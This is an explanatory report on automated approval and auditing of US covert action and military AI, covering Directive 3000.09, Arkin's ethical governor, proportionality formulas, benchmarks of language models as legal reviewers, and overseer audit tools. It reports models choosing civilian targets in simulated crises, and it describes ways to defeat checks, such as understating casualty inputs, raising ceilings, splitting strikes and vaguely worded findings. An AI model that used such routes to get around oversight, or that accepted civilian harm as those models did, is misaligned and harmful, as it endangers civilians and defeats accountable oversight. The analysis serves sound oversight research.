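# Independence of automated oversight for autonomous intelligence and military AI operations

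## How covert and military operations are approved today

Automated oversight means using software to approve, block, monitor or audit what an organisation or its AI systems do. Interest in applying it to intelligence services and armed forces has grown because they are handing more work to AI, while their overseers still read and decide at human speed. No government has publicly acknowledged giving an AI system binding power over covert or lethal action. People carry out today's checks, which were designed for human operators.

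An approval is a decision, made before an action, on whether it may go ahead, such as a commander's decision to authorise a strike on a particular building. An audit is an examination of records, during or after an action, to see whether it followed the rules. For example, an inspector general's staff might go through a month of database queries looking for searches that analysts had no authority to run. An automated overseer is software that makes approval decisions or conducts audits, such as a program that reads every command a team of hacking agents drafts and holds back any aimed at a hospital network. The operating agency is the intelligence service or military command whose actions are subject to approval or audit.

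### Covert action: the finding and notice to Congress

A covert action is a state activity meant to influence conditions abroad while the state's role stays hidden. In the United States, such an action requires a finding, a written determination by the President that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. A finding cannot authorise anything that would breach the Constitution or a federal statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, an August 2019 briefing for legislators. The governing statute, section 3093 of Title 50 of the US Code, also requires the finding to name the agencies that will take a significant part and bars it from authorising an operation retroactively. If an emergency leaves no time to write a finding first, officials must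 record the President's decision when it is made and produce a written finding within 48 hours.

The President then reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances that affect vital US interests, the President may tell only the "Gang of Eight," who are the party leaders of both chambers and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. He must give reasons for the restriction and, after 180 days, either open the finding to all committee members or explain why he will not. If the President gives Congress no advance notice, he must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay, but the statute does not specify a number of days.

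Congress has no veto at any of these stages. Its members can object, ask for changes or withhold money. The Congressional Research Service cites former CIA inspector general L. Britt Snider's view that an administration would think twice before going ahead without the committees' support. Members therefore have political influence, but it depends on their knowing enough to object.

Which congressional committees are notified, and when, also depends on how the executive branch labels the operation. The legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities" and activity that is mainly intelligence collection. Members of Congress have complained that the Defense Department stretches the "traditional military activities" label to cover operations that look very much like covert action.

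A finding covers a whole programme, and the law does not require each step to be submitted to the President or the committees, though the President must tell Congress when conditions change from those he first described. One finding for a covert influence campaign could cover ten thousand messages, none of them read by anyone who approved it. This gap was more or less tolerable with human officers, because a named person with a supervisor wrote each message, but the finding would look the same if software agents wrote them.

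### Weapons reviews and Directive 3000.09

States check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare is legal by conducting a weapons review before its use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under Defense Department rules. Lawyers judge the weapon by its normal, expected use at the time of the review and do not try to foresee every misuse.

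Weapons with autonomous functions face further requirements under Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from its operator. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

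The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many news reports have implied that it does. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) recounts that the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. A human decision about where, when and why to release the weapon can be enough, even if no one manually controls it.

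The directive is distinctive for its senior review. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the weapon is fielded, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Developers must show through realistic testing that the weapon works against an adversary who adapts, and that it completes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot finish within those limits must end the engagement or seek further input from its operator. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The defense authorisation act for fiscal year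 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

The weapons review and the senior review assess a type of weapon and the uses its makers foresee. They do not approve individual strikes, so a missile that passed review can still hit an unlawful target. Once the weapon is in service, commanders and operators decide whether to use it, and they must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

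This division of labour is sensible for a conventional shell, because the shells that leave the factory behave like the one the lawyers examined. It is harder to apply to software that changes after review. The directive therefore requires fresh senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environments "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The threshold for new testing is lower. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive as requiring it after any change in how the system operates, including one that comes from machine learning.

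The weak point is the word "substantially". Suppose a drone's recognition software mistakes 2 in 100 civilian lorries for military ones when officials approve it. The maker retrains the software monthly, and each retraining adds a quarter of a percentage point to the error rate. No single update looks substantial, but after twelve the rate is 5 in 100, two and a half times what the officials accepted. Testers would catch this drift if they compared each version with the one that passed review, but they would probably miss it if they compared it only with last month's version.

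The rule works only if someone keeps monitoring the system after it is deployed. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but one would expect these officials to know. The GAO judged the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is guidance and weaker than a directive.

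### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a reissued directive or public account of whether the Pentagon had met the deadline. The Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but that notice doesn't have to be public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and it may no longer be in force.

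It is not yet clear whether the update will weaken the directive. The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. Senator Ruben Gallego took the first phrase as a warning. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if it compressed testing or curtailed commanders' judgment. The letter shows that a legislator was worried before any draft was public, but it is not evidence that safeguards have been removed.

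*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for broadening the directive to treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. It also notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July, takes a more modest position and favours updating the existing definitions. A Senate committee has backed a bill that would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

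NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 order on AI in national security, along with its attached guidance. The guidance included a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI and set minimum risk practices for others. The new memorandum requires a replacement policy, also within 90 days, and a classified annex.

The clearest loosening of reviews on the public record applies only to counter-drone weapons. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth told the services to finish legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and not to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders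 should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The memo does not change the rules on operational use, but it makes refusing a request more work than approving one, which can push reviewers toward approval. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the final wording may differ from these first accounts.

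### What AI is publicly known to do

Target recommendation is the best-documented military use. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg's Katrina Manson in 2024 that machine-learning software had helped identify targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. The official said people checked the software's output at every step. The projects in the GAO survey also include tools that identify targets automatically and process surveillance data. In these cases, a person at least formally decides whether to act on the software's output.

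The most detailed public case of AI use in cyber operations comes from the AI company Anthropic. It reported in November 2025 that hackers it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Outsiders have had no way to verify that figure. American agencies disclose much less. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had made its cyber intelligence centre a full mission centre and was already fielding new tools. He did not say which of those tools, if any, used AI.

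Ellis was more forthcoming about analysis. In the speech, which Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covers, he said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also described plans for AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards in the coming years. Within a decade, officers are to manage teams of AI agents, with AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Ellis did not explain how anyone would oversee those agents or say whether they would be used for covert action as well as analysis.

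The Pentagon's largest announced step, a new Autonomous Warfare Command, is also still a plan. Hegseth proposed it on 30 September 2026, and an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for an initial capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, although the memo's signatories note that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not legislate.

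Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the United States has or is developing lethal weapons that choose their own targets. The department is not publicly known to use any frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, inside autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which covers Anthropic's refusal to allow that use.

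Target recommendation, hacking and intelligence analysis are the uses with the most public evidence, but the Pentagon's strictest review for autonomy, under Directive 3000.09, mostly does not cover them. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. The Department of Defense also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, so senior officials need not review a missile that an operator fires at a target the software suggested. The CSIS proposal to treat the kill chain as a weapon would close part of that gap, but it would not cover cyber operations or analysis.

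### The double black box

*The Double Black Box* (2025), by Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor who has worked as a lawyer for the National Security Council, describes an underlying problem with national security agencies' use of AI. Classification already hides from the public what these agencies do and why. Many AI systems are also opaque, because even their makers often cannot explain how a given input led to a given output. The "double black box" is the combination of a secret agency and an opaque system.

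Democracies rely on members of the intelligence committees, inspectors general and agency lawyers to see secret information that voters cannot, and to object on their behalf. Deeks worries that AI makes this work harder. A committee member can ask an officer why he put a man on a target list, and the officer has to answer, though he may be wrong or evasive. If the reason is that a model gave the man a score of 0.87, the officer may be unable to explain further. The researchers best able to analyze the model mostly have no access to it. Secrecy also covers the weapon reviews that are supposed to reassure the public. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

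A model's judgment is in principle easier to examine than a human's, which is also opaque, since people invent reasons after the fact. An examiner can run the same case through a model a thousand times, change one detail, and see whether the answer changes, which would not be practical with an official. But the examiner needs the model, the data and the clearance to use both, so secrecy rules limit who can run the test.

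### Speed, volume and the shortage of cleared people

The first argument for machine overseers is speed. Anthropic said that the AI in the 2025 hacking campaign made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second. If agents sent one request every second and a human reviewer needed five minutes for each, 300 more would be waiting by the time the reviewer decided on the first. The reviewer could slow the agents to human pace, which would remove the reason for using them, or approve requests without properly checking them. Software could in principle rule on each request as it arrived.

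Pentagon policy already accepts a version of the argument from speed. The department's directive on autonomous weapons exempts from senior review certain operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. The exemption is limited to defence and to materiel targets such as incoming missiles. A covert influence campaign or a planned strike on a building rarely has to happen within a second, so the agency running it can usually choose how fast to act. The argument from speed is much weaker for those operations than for missile defence or a fight inside a computer network.

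Volume is the more general argument for automated oversight, because it holds even when nothing is urgent. An agency whose officers each manage a team of agents would produce more logs, drafts and decisions than its lawyers and inspectors could read. Today they can read only a sample. An automated auditor could read everything and pass unusual cases to a person, though its usefulness would depend on how many cases it flags and whether they are the right ones.

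Finally, secrecy limits who can review a covert action. Under the narrowest form of congressional notice, eight legislators learn of it. The Congressional Research Service warns that when only a few outsiders have access, they may miss essential details and accept premises that wider scrutiny would reject. An automated overseer could work inside the classified network without letting more people know the secret.

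Some of that shortage is by choice. In 2023, the Pentagon division that promotes its responsible-AI guidelines received authority to hire ten people. It had filled three of the posts by February 2026, KJZZ reports, and the GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Automated oversight would still require such people, because someone with a clearance has to test the overseer, read its alerts and notice if it stops sending them even though there are problems to report. If the overseer is itself an opaque model on a classified network, those few people have to understand two opaque systems instead of one.

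## AI that approves or blocks an action beforehand

Before software can approve an action, someone has to turn the legal rules into checks it can run on the information it receives. Researchers have worked on this for almost twenty years, mostly for weapons. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

### The ethical governor

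Arkin set out the idea in a 2007 report. According to its abstract, reproduced in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots*, the report provides theory and design recommendations for keeping a robot's lethal actions within the law of war. The US Army's research office paid for further work, and by 2009 Arkin's team had a prototype running in a simulator.

The name comes from the mechanical governor that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the part of a robot that chooses actions and the part that operates the hardware. Every lethal command must pass through it, and it blocks any that fail its checks.

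The governor first checks the certainty of the robot's sensor data about the target. If it is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire. The governor then compares the situation with a list of prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking anything close to a cultural landmark, and a single match blocks the attack. Next it checks for an obligation, meaning a rule of engagement that requires force. Without one, the robot holds its fire even if nothing forbids the attack. Finally, the governor selects the most effective weapon available and searches for the release point that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great, it tries a less powerful weapon.

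The prototype used a small table to define "too great". Each target had a military necessity rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allowed no collateral damage, 2 allowed low damage, 3 and 4 allowed medium damage, and 5 allowed high damage. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical, but the structure has a weakness whatever the values are. Changing the law-of-war prohibitions requires authorisation from two people, but someone who wanted to push through an attack with heavy expected casualties could instead raise the target's rating from 2 to 5.

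The team demonstrated the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings, and it permitted the attack even though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

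The demonstrations show that the logic works when the information it receives is accurate. The simulator supplied the position of the hospital, the identity of the soldiers and the reach of each bomb. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption, and the demonstrations did not measure how often the governor would make mistakes with real sensors.

The design would also send military lawyers a message so they could review the action afterward, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. When the science writer Paul Hyman asked whether the Defense Department intended to use the architecture, Arkin said that was a question for the department. He said researchers get little or no feedback after they hand in a finished project.

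### Legal tests in the targeting cycle

Armed forces already have a set order of work for choosing and attacking targets, and a later design builds its checks around it. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a 2022 position paper, took the targeting cycle of NATO and the US military and worked out which legal test belongs at each stage:

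1. **Goal analysis.** The commander works out what the operation is meant to achieve. No legal test applies yet, but the goal affects how much military advantage a target offers.
2. **Target analysis.** Staff verify that the target is a military one. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the law requires the commander to choose the one that endangers civilians least.
3. **Capability analysis.** Staff compare weapons and methods of attack. They discard illegal weapons, rule out any attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the advantage gained (the proportionality rule), and look for ways to reduce the harm further.
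4. **Capability assignment.** The commander matches weapons to targets and sends out the order. Staff repeat the earlier tests as details change.
5. **Execution.** The unit carrying out the attack keeps checking until it can no longer call the weapon back.
6. **Assessment.** Staff record the effects, including damage to civilians, and feed them into the next round.

Kwik and colleagues write the proportionality rule as a formula:

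IH / MA ≤ p

IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the expected military advantage, and p is the highest ratio of IH to MA that still counts as lawful. Suppose staff score an attack's harm at 8 and its advantage at 2, and p is 3. The ratio is 4, so the attack is illegal. If they rescore the advantage at 4, the ratio falls to 2 and the attack becomes legal, although the expected harm to civilians is the same. The law of war gives no value for p and no common unit for weighing military advantage against civilian harm.

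The formula for minimising harm selects the attack with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, which is not always the attack that kills the fewest people. A light bomb with a harm score of 2 and an advantage score of 4 has a ratio of 0.5. A heavy bomb with scores of 9 and 20 has a ratio of 0.45, so the formula selects the heavy bomb. Kwik and colleagues use this ratio because the law does not expect commanders to give up too much military advantage to spare civilians. A lawyer could still argue against the heavy bomb, but the programmer would already have decided the question by building this formula into the system.

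*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) turns the stages into connected software modules. One group of modules, which could use machine learning, lists the possible attacks, removes those aimed at unlawful targets, predicts the results of the rest and scores them for military advantage and civilian welfare. Another group applies the legal tests as explicit rules, so a reviewer can see which test an attack failed. The system then takes the attacks that pass every test and ranks them by military advantage. If none passes, it offers no attack. A commander could also delegate a single test to the software and carry out the others personally.

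Because an attack's effects are uncertain, the scores are averages of the possible results, weighted by probability. An average can hide a small chance of many deaths. An attack with a nine in ten chance of killing no civilians and a one in ten chance of killing thirty has an expected toll of three, the same as an attack that is certain to kill three. A commander might well refuse the first attack, but the proportionality test would treat the two alike unless the scoring gave extra weight to large death tolls.

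Kwik and colleagues make clear that this system is hypothetical. Zurek and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on some of the legal tests, but they assume a module that can separate lawful targets from unlawful ones. They think the main difficulty is scoring harm and advantage, and that the legal reasoning that follows is comparatively easy. They suggest either a formula that uses weapon data and the number of people nearby, or a model trained on outcomes that human annotators have scored. Both methods rely on judgements made before the operation by people who may never see the target.

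### What fixed rules can settle

Fixed rules work best when the answer is already on record. Software can compare coordinates or dates to check whether an aim point lies inside the permitted area, whether a hospital on the no-strike list is within 500 metres of it, and whether the authority for the operation has expired. The check gives the same result at any hour, and an auditor can repeat it a year later. Tired people make mistakes of this kind, so an automated overseer that did nothing else would still be useful.

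Even these rules depend on good records. A clinic that opened last week will not appear on last month's no-strike list. The law also has exceptions that a simple prohibition omits. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to launch attacks and ignores a warning to stop. Code that blocks every attack near a hospital will sometimes block a lawful one, but for a machine that is a safer mistake than allowing an unlawful one.

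Proportionality is much harder to program. Zurek and colleagues observe that every commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten, and a simple formula can capture that preference. It is less clear whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. The legal test is what a reasonable attacker would do in the circumstances, but two reasonable commanders can reach different answers, and a programmer has to choose one of them.

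The same is true of people whose status is in doubt. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but a man loading boxes onto a lorry could be moving ammunition or groceries. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it does not specify what percentage counts as doubt. If the programmer sets the threshold at 90 per cent confidence that a person is a lawful target, and the scores are accurate, one in ten of the people who only just reach it will be a civilian. Aircraft are easier to identify, and Zurek and colleagues expect software to be able to tell military ones from civilian ones in the near future.

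Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, warn that turning judgements like these into numerical thresholds can narrow a commander's thinking and steer it toward the machine's choice. The risk is real, but a written threshold has an advantage over a commander's instinct because other people can read it and object to it.

### One strike request

Suppose a command wants to bomb a warehouse where an armed group assembles drones. Its staff fill in a request, and an automated overseer checks it. The warehouse is inside the permitted area, no protected site is nearby, and the authority runs until Friday. Staff enter 3 for expected civilian deaths. The ceiling for the operation is 5, so the request passes.

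Now suppose families have moved into the building next door and the correct estimate is 8. Someone enters 3, perhaps to get the strike approved or because they used an old survey. The software compares 3 with the ceiling of 5, and the check passes. The check also passes if staff enter 8 but the command has already raised the ceiling to 10.

| Version of the request | True estimate | Number entered | Ceiling | Result |
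|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate entry | 3 | 3 | 5 | Pass |
| Understated entry | 8 | 3 | 5 | Pass |
| Raised ceiling | 8 | 8 | 10 | Pass |

The code is identical in all three versions, so an inspector who examined only the code would find nothing wrong. The protection depends on who controls the inputs and the ceiling. If the overseer made its own estimate from data that the command could not edit, it would compare 8 with 5 and block the understated request. It would still approve the request with the raised ceiling unless someone outside the command controlled the ceiling.

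Under the proportionality rule, a more important target can justify more expected civilian harm, so a fixed ceiling on that harm would sometimes block a lawful attack. But if the ceiling can be changed, whoever sets it makes the proportionality judgement, and the software only checks whether the expected harm exceeds it.

The command could also get around a per-request ceiling of five expected deaths by dividing the operation into two strikes with four expected deaths each. To catch this, the overseer would need to keep a running total of expected deaths and have a rule for deciding which strikes to count together.

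In practice, the civilian estimate comes from staff and from other software. Shoker and Dorsey discuss a Pentagon report on its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works on reducing harm to civilians. According to the report, the centre developed a "civilian environment layer" for Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting platform, and its AI tools cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent during an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified these claims, and Shoker and Dorsey point out that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, which leaves fewer specialists to notice when a civilian estimate is too low.

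### Language models as legal reviewers

A language model could read the whole file, including the number on the form. If a surveillance report mentioned washing lines and children's bicycles next to the warehouse, the model might question an estimate of 3. It could also explain its objection in a written legal opinion, which a commander could answer. The University of Amsterdam's *Legaid a critical study of AI legal assistants in the military domain* anticipates that military chatbots will be used for legal advice, including assessments of planned operations. It names GenAI.mil in the United States and DefGPT in the Netherlands as chatbots that armed forces have already adopted, though adopting a chatbot is very different from letting it approve a strike.

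The disadvantage of using a language model is that an inspector can't look up how much civilian harm it will tolerate, as they could with a fixed numerical limit such as 5 or 10. They can only infer its tolerance from its answers, and that tolerance may change with the wording of a request or the next version of the model.

Models answer questions about the written rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o did best, with averages of 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. Guessing among the three options would score about 33 per cent. Even the stronger models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

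This is mainly a test of legal knowledge. One sample question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive, as a reviewer of real strikes would have to.

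Models also tend to refuse requests that are openly unlawful. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Luxembourg Tech School gave eight models 322 prompts designed to elicit violations, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent. *The Law-Following AI Framework* calls this behaviour encouraging but fragile. The experiment was also an easy test, because an officer who wanted approval for an unlawful strike would be unlikely to describe it as unlawful.

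Models perform worse when they have to make decisions themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 as planners. All three chose some civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. GPT-4o had tied for first place on the questions about legal rules and refused nearly all the openly unlawful prompts, but neither result predicted its behaviour as a planner well.

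Drinkall also found that the models accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. An agency that replaced one model with another could therefore change how much harm its overseer allowed without anyone having to approve a new limit.

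Newer models still make legal mistakes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in early 2026 on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, respecting the legal constraints 92 per cent of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop in the field, respected them 31 per cent of the time. Compressing it to run faster cut its score to 7.5 per cent.

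Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of the violations, more than any other type, though this may partly reflect how often the scenarios raised the issue. Another 27 per cent involved protected sites, and a simple map check could have caught many of those. Most violations occurred because the model failed to recognise that a legal constraint applied. When the models could reason at length before answering, compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

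Conflicting information caused more trouble. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to follow one version of events and ignore the other. The score measures tactics, not legality, but the weakness matters for an overseer because the best clue that someone has understated a civilian estimate may be a contradictory report elsewhere in the file.

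These simulations tested models that plan attacks, and a model that reviews other people's plans might do better or worse. Li and colleagues came closest to testing reviewers when they used three language models as judges to score each proposed action against checklists that experts in military law had helped to write. On a sample of 27 scenarios, pairs of judges agreed 87 per cent of the time, and their scores correlated strongly with those of human experts. This suggests that a model can be a useful reviewer when lawyers give it narrow questions. But all three judges were also among the nine models being tested, so they were partly scoring their own answers.

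Even a fairly accurate AI reviewer would make many mistakes at wartime volume. Shoker and Dorsey report that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in its war with Iran. Suppose 20 of 1,000 daily strike requests are unlawful, and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of those but also blocks 5 per cent of the lawful ones. Each day it would approve 2 unlawful strikes and issue 67 refusals, 49 of them wrong. Officers who found that nearly three in four refusals were mistaken would probably start to ignore them.

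To develop better tests, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2024), announced seven contracts in December 2024 under a programme called ASIMOV, each taking a different approach to assessing the ethics of autonomous weapons. DARPA's *ASIMOV* aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. DARPA also asked for a prototype evaluation system in its call for proposals. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a 24-month programme and compares the planned benchmarks to the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. ASIMOV could therefore help officials decide whether a system is fit for a type of mission, but it is not designed to approve individual strikes.

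Shoker and Dorsey, one of whom formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, write that the safety tests AI companies run before selling a model do not cover international law or military decision support. They argue that testing a model alone is not enough, because the result also depends on the data, the interface and officers who may have only seconds to respond.

On this evidence, combining the two methods would make sense. Fixed rules would enforce the limits on place, time and protected sites, and a language model would check the file for contradictions. The model could refer a request to a lawyer, but it could not approve one that the rules had blocked. Its false alarms would still take time to check, and a person would still judge proportionality.

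### Approving a covert action

Covert action is harder to check because its legality depends much less on things that software can measure. An automated overseer could check simple requirements, such as whether the President has signed a finding, whether it names the agency making the request, and whether it covers the country where the operation would take place. But a covert influence campaign might pass all these checks, with an accurate estimate of zero civilian deaths, and still be illegal.

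An AI that reviews a covert action beforehand may have to rely on the purpose the agency states in its request. American law forbids any covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion, policies or the media in the United States. If an agency ran a Spanish-language campaign about an election in Latin America and the posts spread to readers in Miami, the posts alone would not show whether the agency intended that. Investigators can sometimes check a casualty estimate against what happened on the ground, but a stated purpose is much harder to disprove.

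Deniability worsens the information an overseer receives. The planners of a covert action prepare a false account of who is behind it and share the true one with very few people. An overseer that received only the false account could not judge the real operation. If it received the true one, its records would become evidence of the state's role, so the agency would have a reason to put as little in them as possible.

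A lawful campaign can still be bad policy if exposure would damage an alliance or if the campaign would help one unpleasant faction against another. A language model could list these risks, but the decision belongs to the President, who has to answer for it.

Automated approval could still narrow the gap between a finding and the individual messages sent under it, because a language model could compare every draft with the finding before the message was sent. A model could plausibly flag a draft that attacked a parliamentary candidate if the finding authorised a campaign to discourage recruitment by an armed group, but the same draft might pass if the finding authorised efforts to "promote stability" in the region. The wording of the finding would matter as much as the ceiling did in the strike request, and an agency that wanted more freedom would have good reason to ask for vague wording.

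## AI that audits actions during and after an operation

Software that approves a strike has to rely on the planners' forecast, but an auditor can compare the forecast with what happened. Suppose the staff who understated the warehouse estimate forecast an average of 3 civilian deaths per strike over fifty strikes, and later assessments found an average of 7. An auditor would have good reason to ask how they made their estimates, but the fifty strikes would already have taken place. An audit is better at exposing a pattern of errors than at preventing a single disaster, unless it happens quickly enough for someone to intervene during the operation.

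Audits are better suited to surveillance data than to strikes. Misuse of a database usually leaves a record, and an agency can delete information it should not have kept, so even a late discovery is useful.

### From log entry to remedy

An audit starts with a log, a file in which a computer system automatically records what its users do. Suppose an analyst at an intelligence agency looks up her former husband's phone records. The database logs her name, the time, the number she searched for and her export of the results. Audit software compares the entry with her usual work and flags it, because the number is not linked to any open case and she has searched for it six times in a month.

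The flag shows a human reviewer where to look. The reviewer might discover that police found the number in a suspect's phone that morning, and close the matter. If nothing explains the searches, the reviewer questions the analyst and her supervisor. If the searches were improper, the agency can delete the exported records, withdraw her access, discipline her or, if secrecy rules allow, tell the former husband.

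These audits depend on how detailed the log is. Vieth and Wetzling (2019) warn in *Data-driven Intelligence Oversight* that an entry that records only "file changed" is of little use to an overseer, who also needs to know who changed the file, when and how.

Overseers can read logs inside the agency's live systems or take copies away. Live access lets them inspect operations in progress and react sooner. With a copy, they can use their own analysis software, and nobody at the agency can alter the copy afterwards. Practitioners told Vieth and Wetzling that overseers should ideally have both.

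### Seven tools for overseers

Vieth and Wetzling, then researchers at a Berlin think tank, worried that European intelligence agencies were automating their work while many of their overseers still relied on paper. They proposed seven tools, a few of which oversight bodies were already using.

| Tool | What it is meant to find |
|---|---|
| Data minimisation check | Protected data that the agency's filters should have removed |
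| Hidden pattern detector | Unusual or abusive use of databases |
| Data-sharing alert | Risky transfers to foreign services |
| Deletion monitor | Data that the agency kept too long or deleted at a suspicious time |
| Authorisation tracker | Collection or use that goes beyond a warrant |
| Risk assessment | The agency systems that most need an inspection |
| Talks with telecom companies | Collection that differs from what the warrant allowed |

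Many of the tools need direct access, which lets overseers log into an agency's working systems and retrieve and analyse data they choose. In 2019 Vieth and Wetzling identified oversight bodies with direct access in six countries: Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. British, Danish and Norwegian inspectors used terminals on the agencies' premises, while the Swiss could log in remotely. Agencies could still block overseers from some parts of their systems. The main benefit of direct access is that agency staff can't predict what overseers will look at, whereas they can when overseers have to ask for each file.

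The data minimisation check tests an agency's filters by searching the data left after filtering. If the law bars domestic phone numbers from a foreign intelligence database, a script can search for numbers with the domestic country code. Overseers can also search for protected people, such as lawyers, without showing the agency the list of names. Repeating the test would give overseers an error rate for the filter.

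The pattern detector would catch the analyst in the example above. It could use anything from simple averages to machine learning. Some software can also replay a user's searches in order, which may reveal a sensible reason for behaviour that looked odd in isolation.

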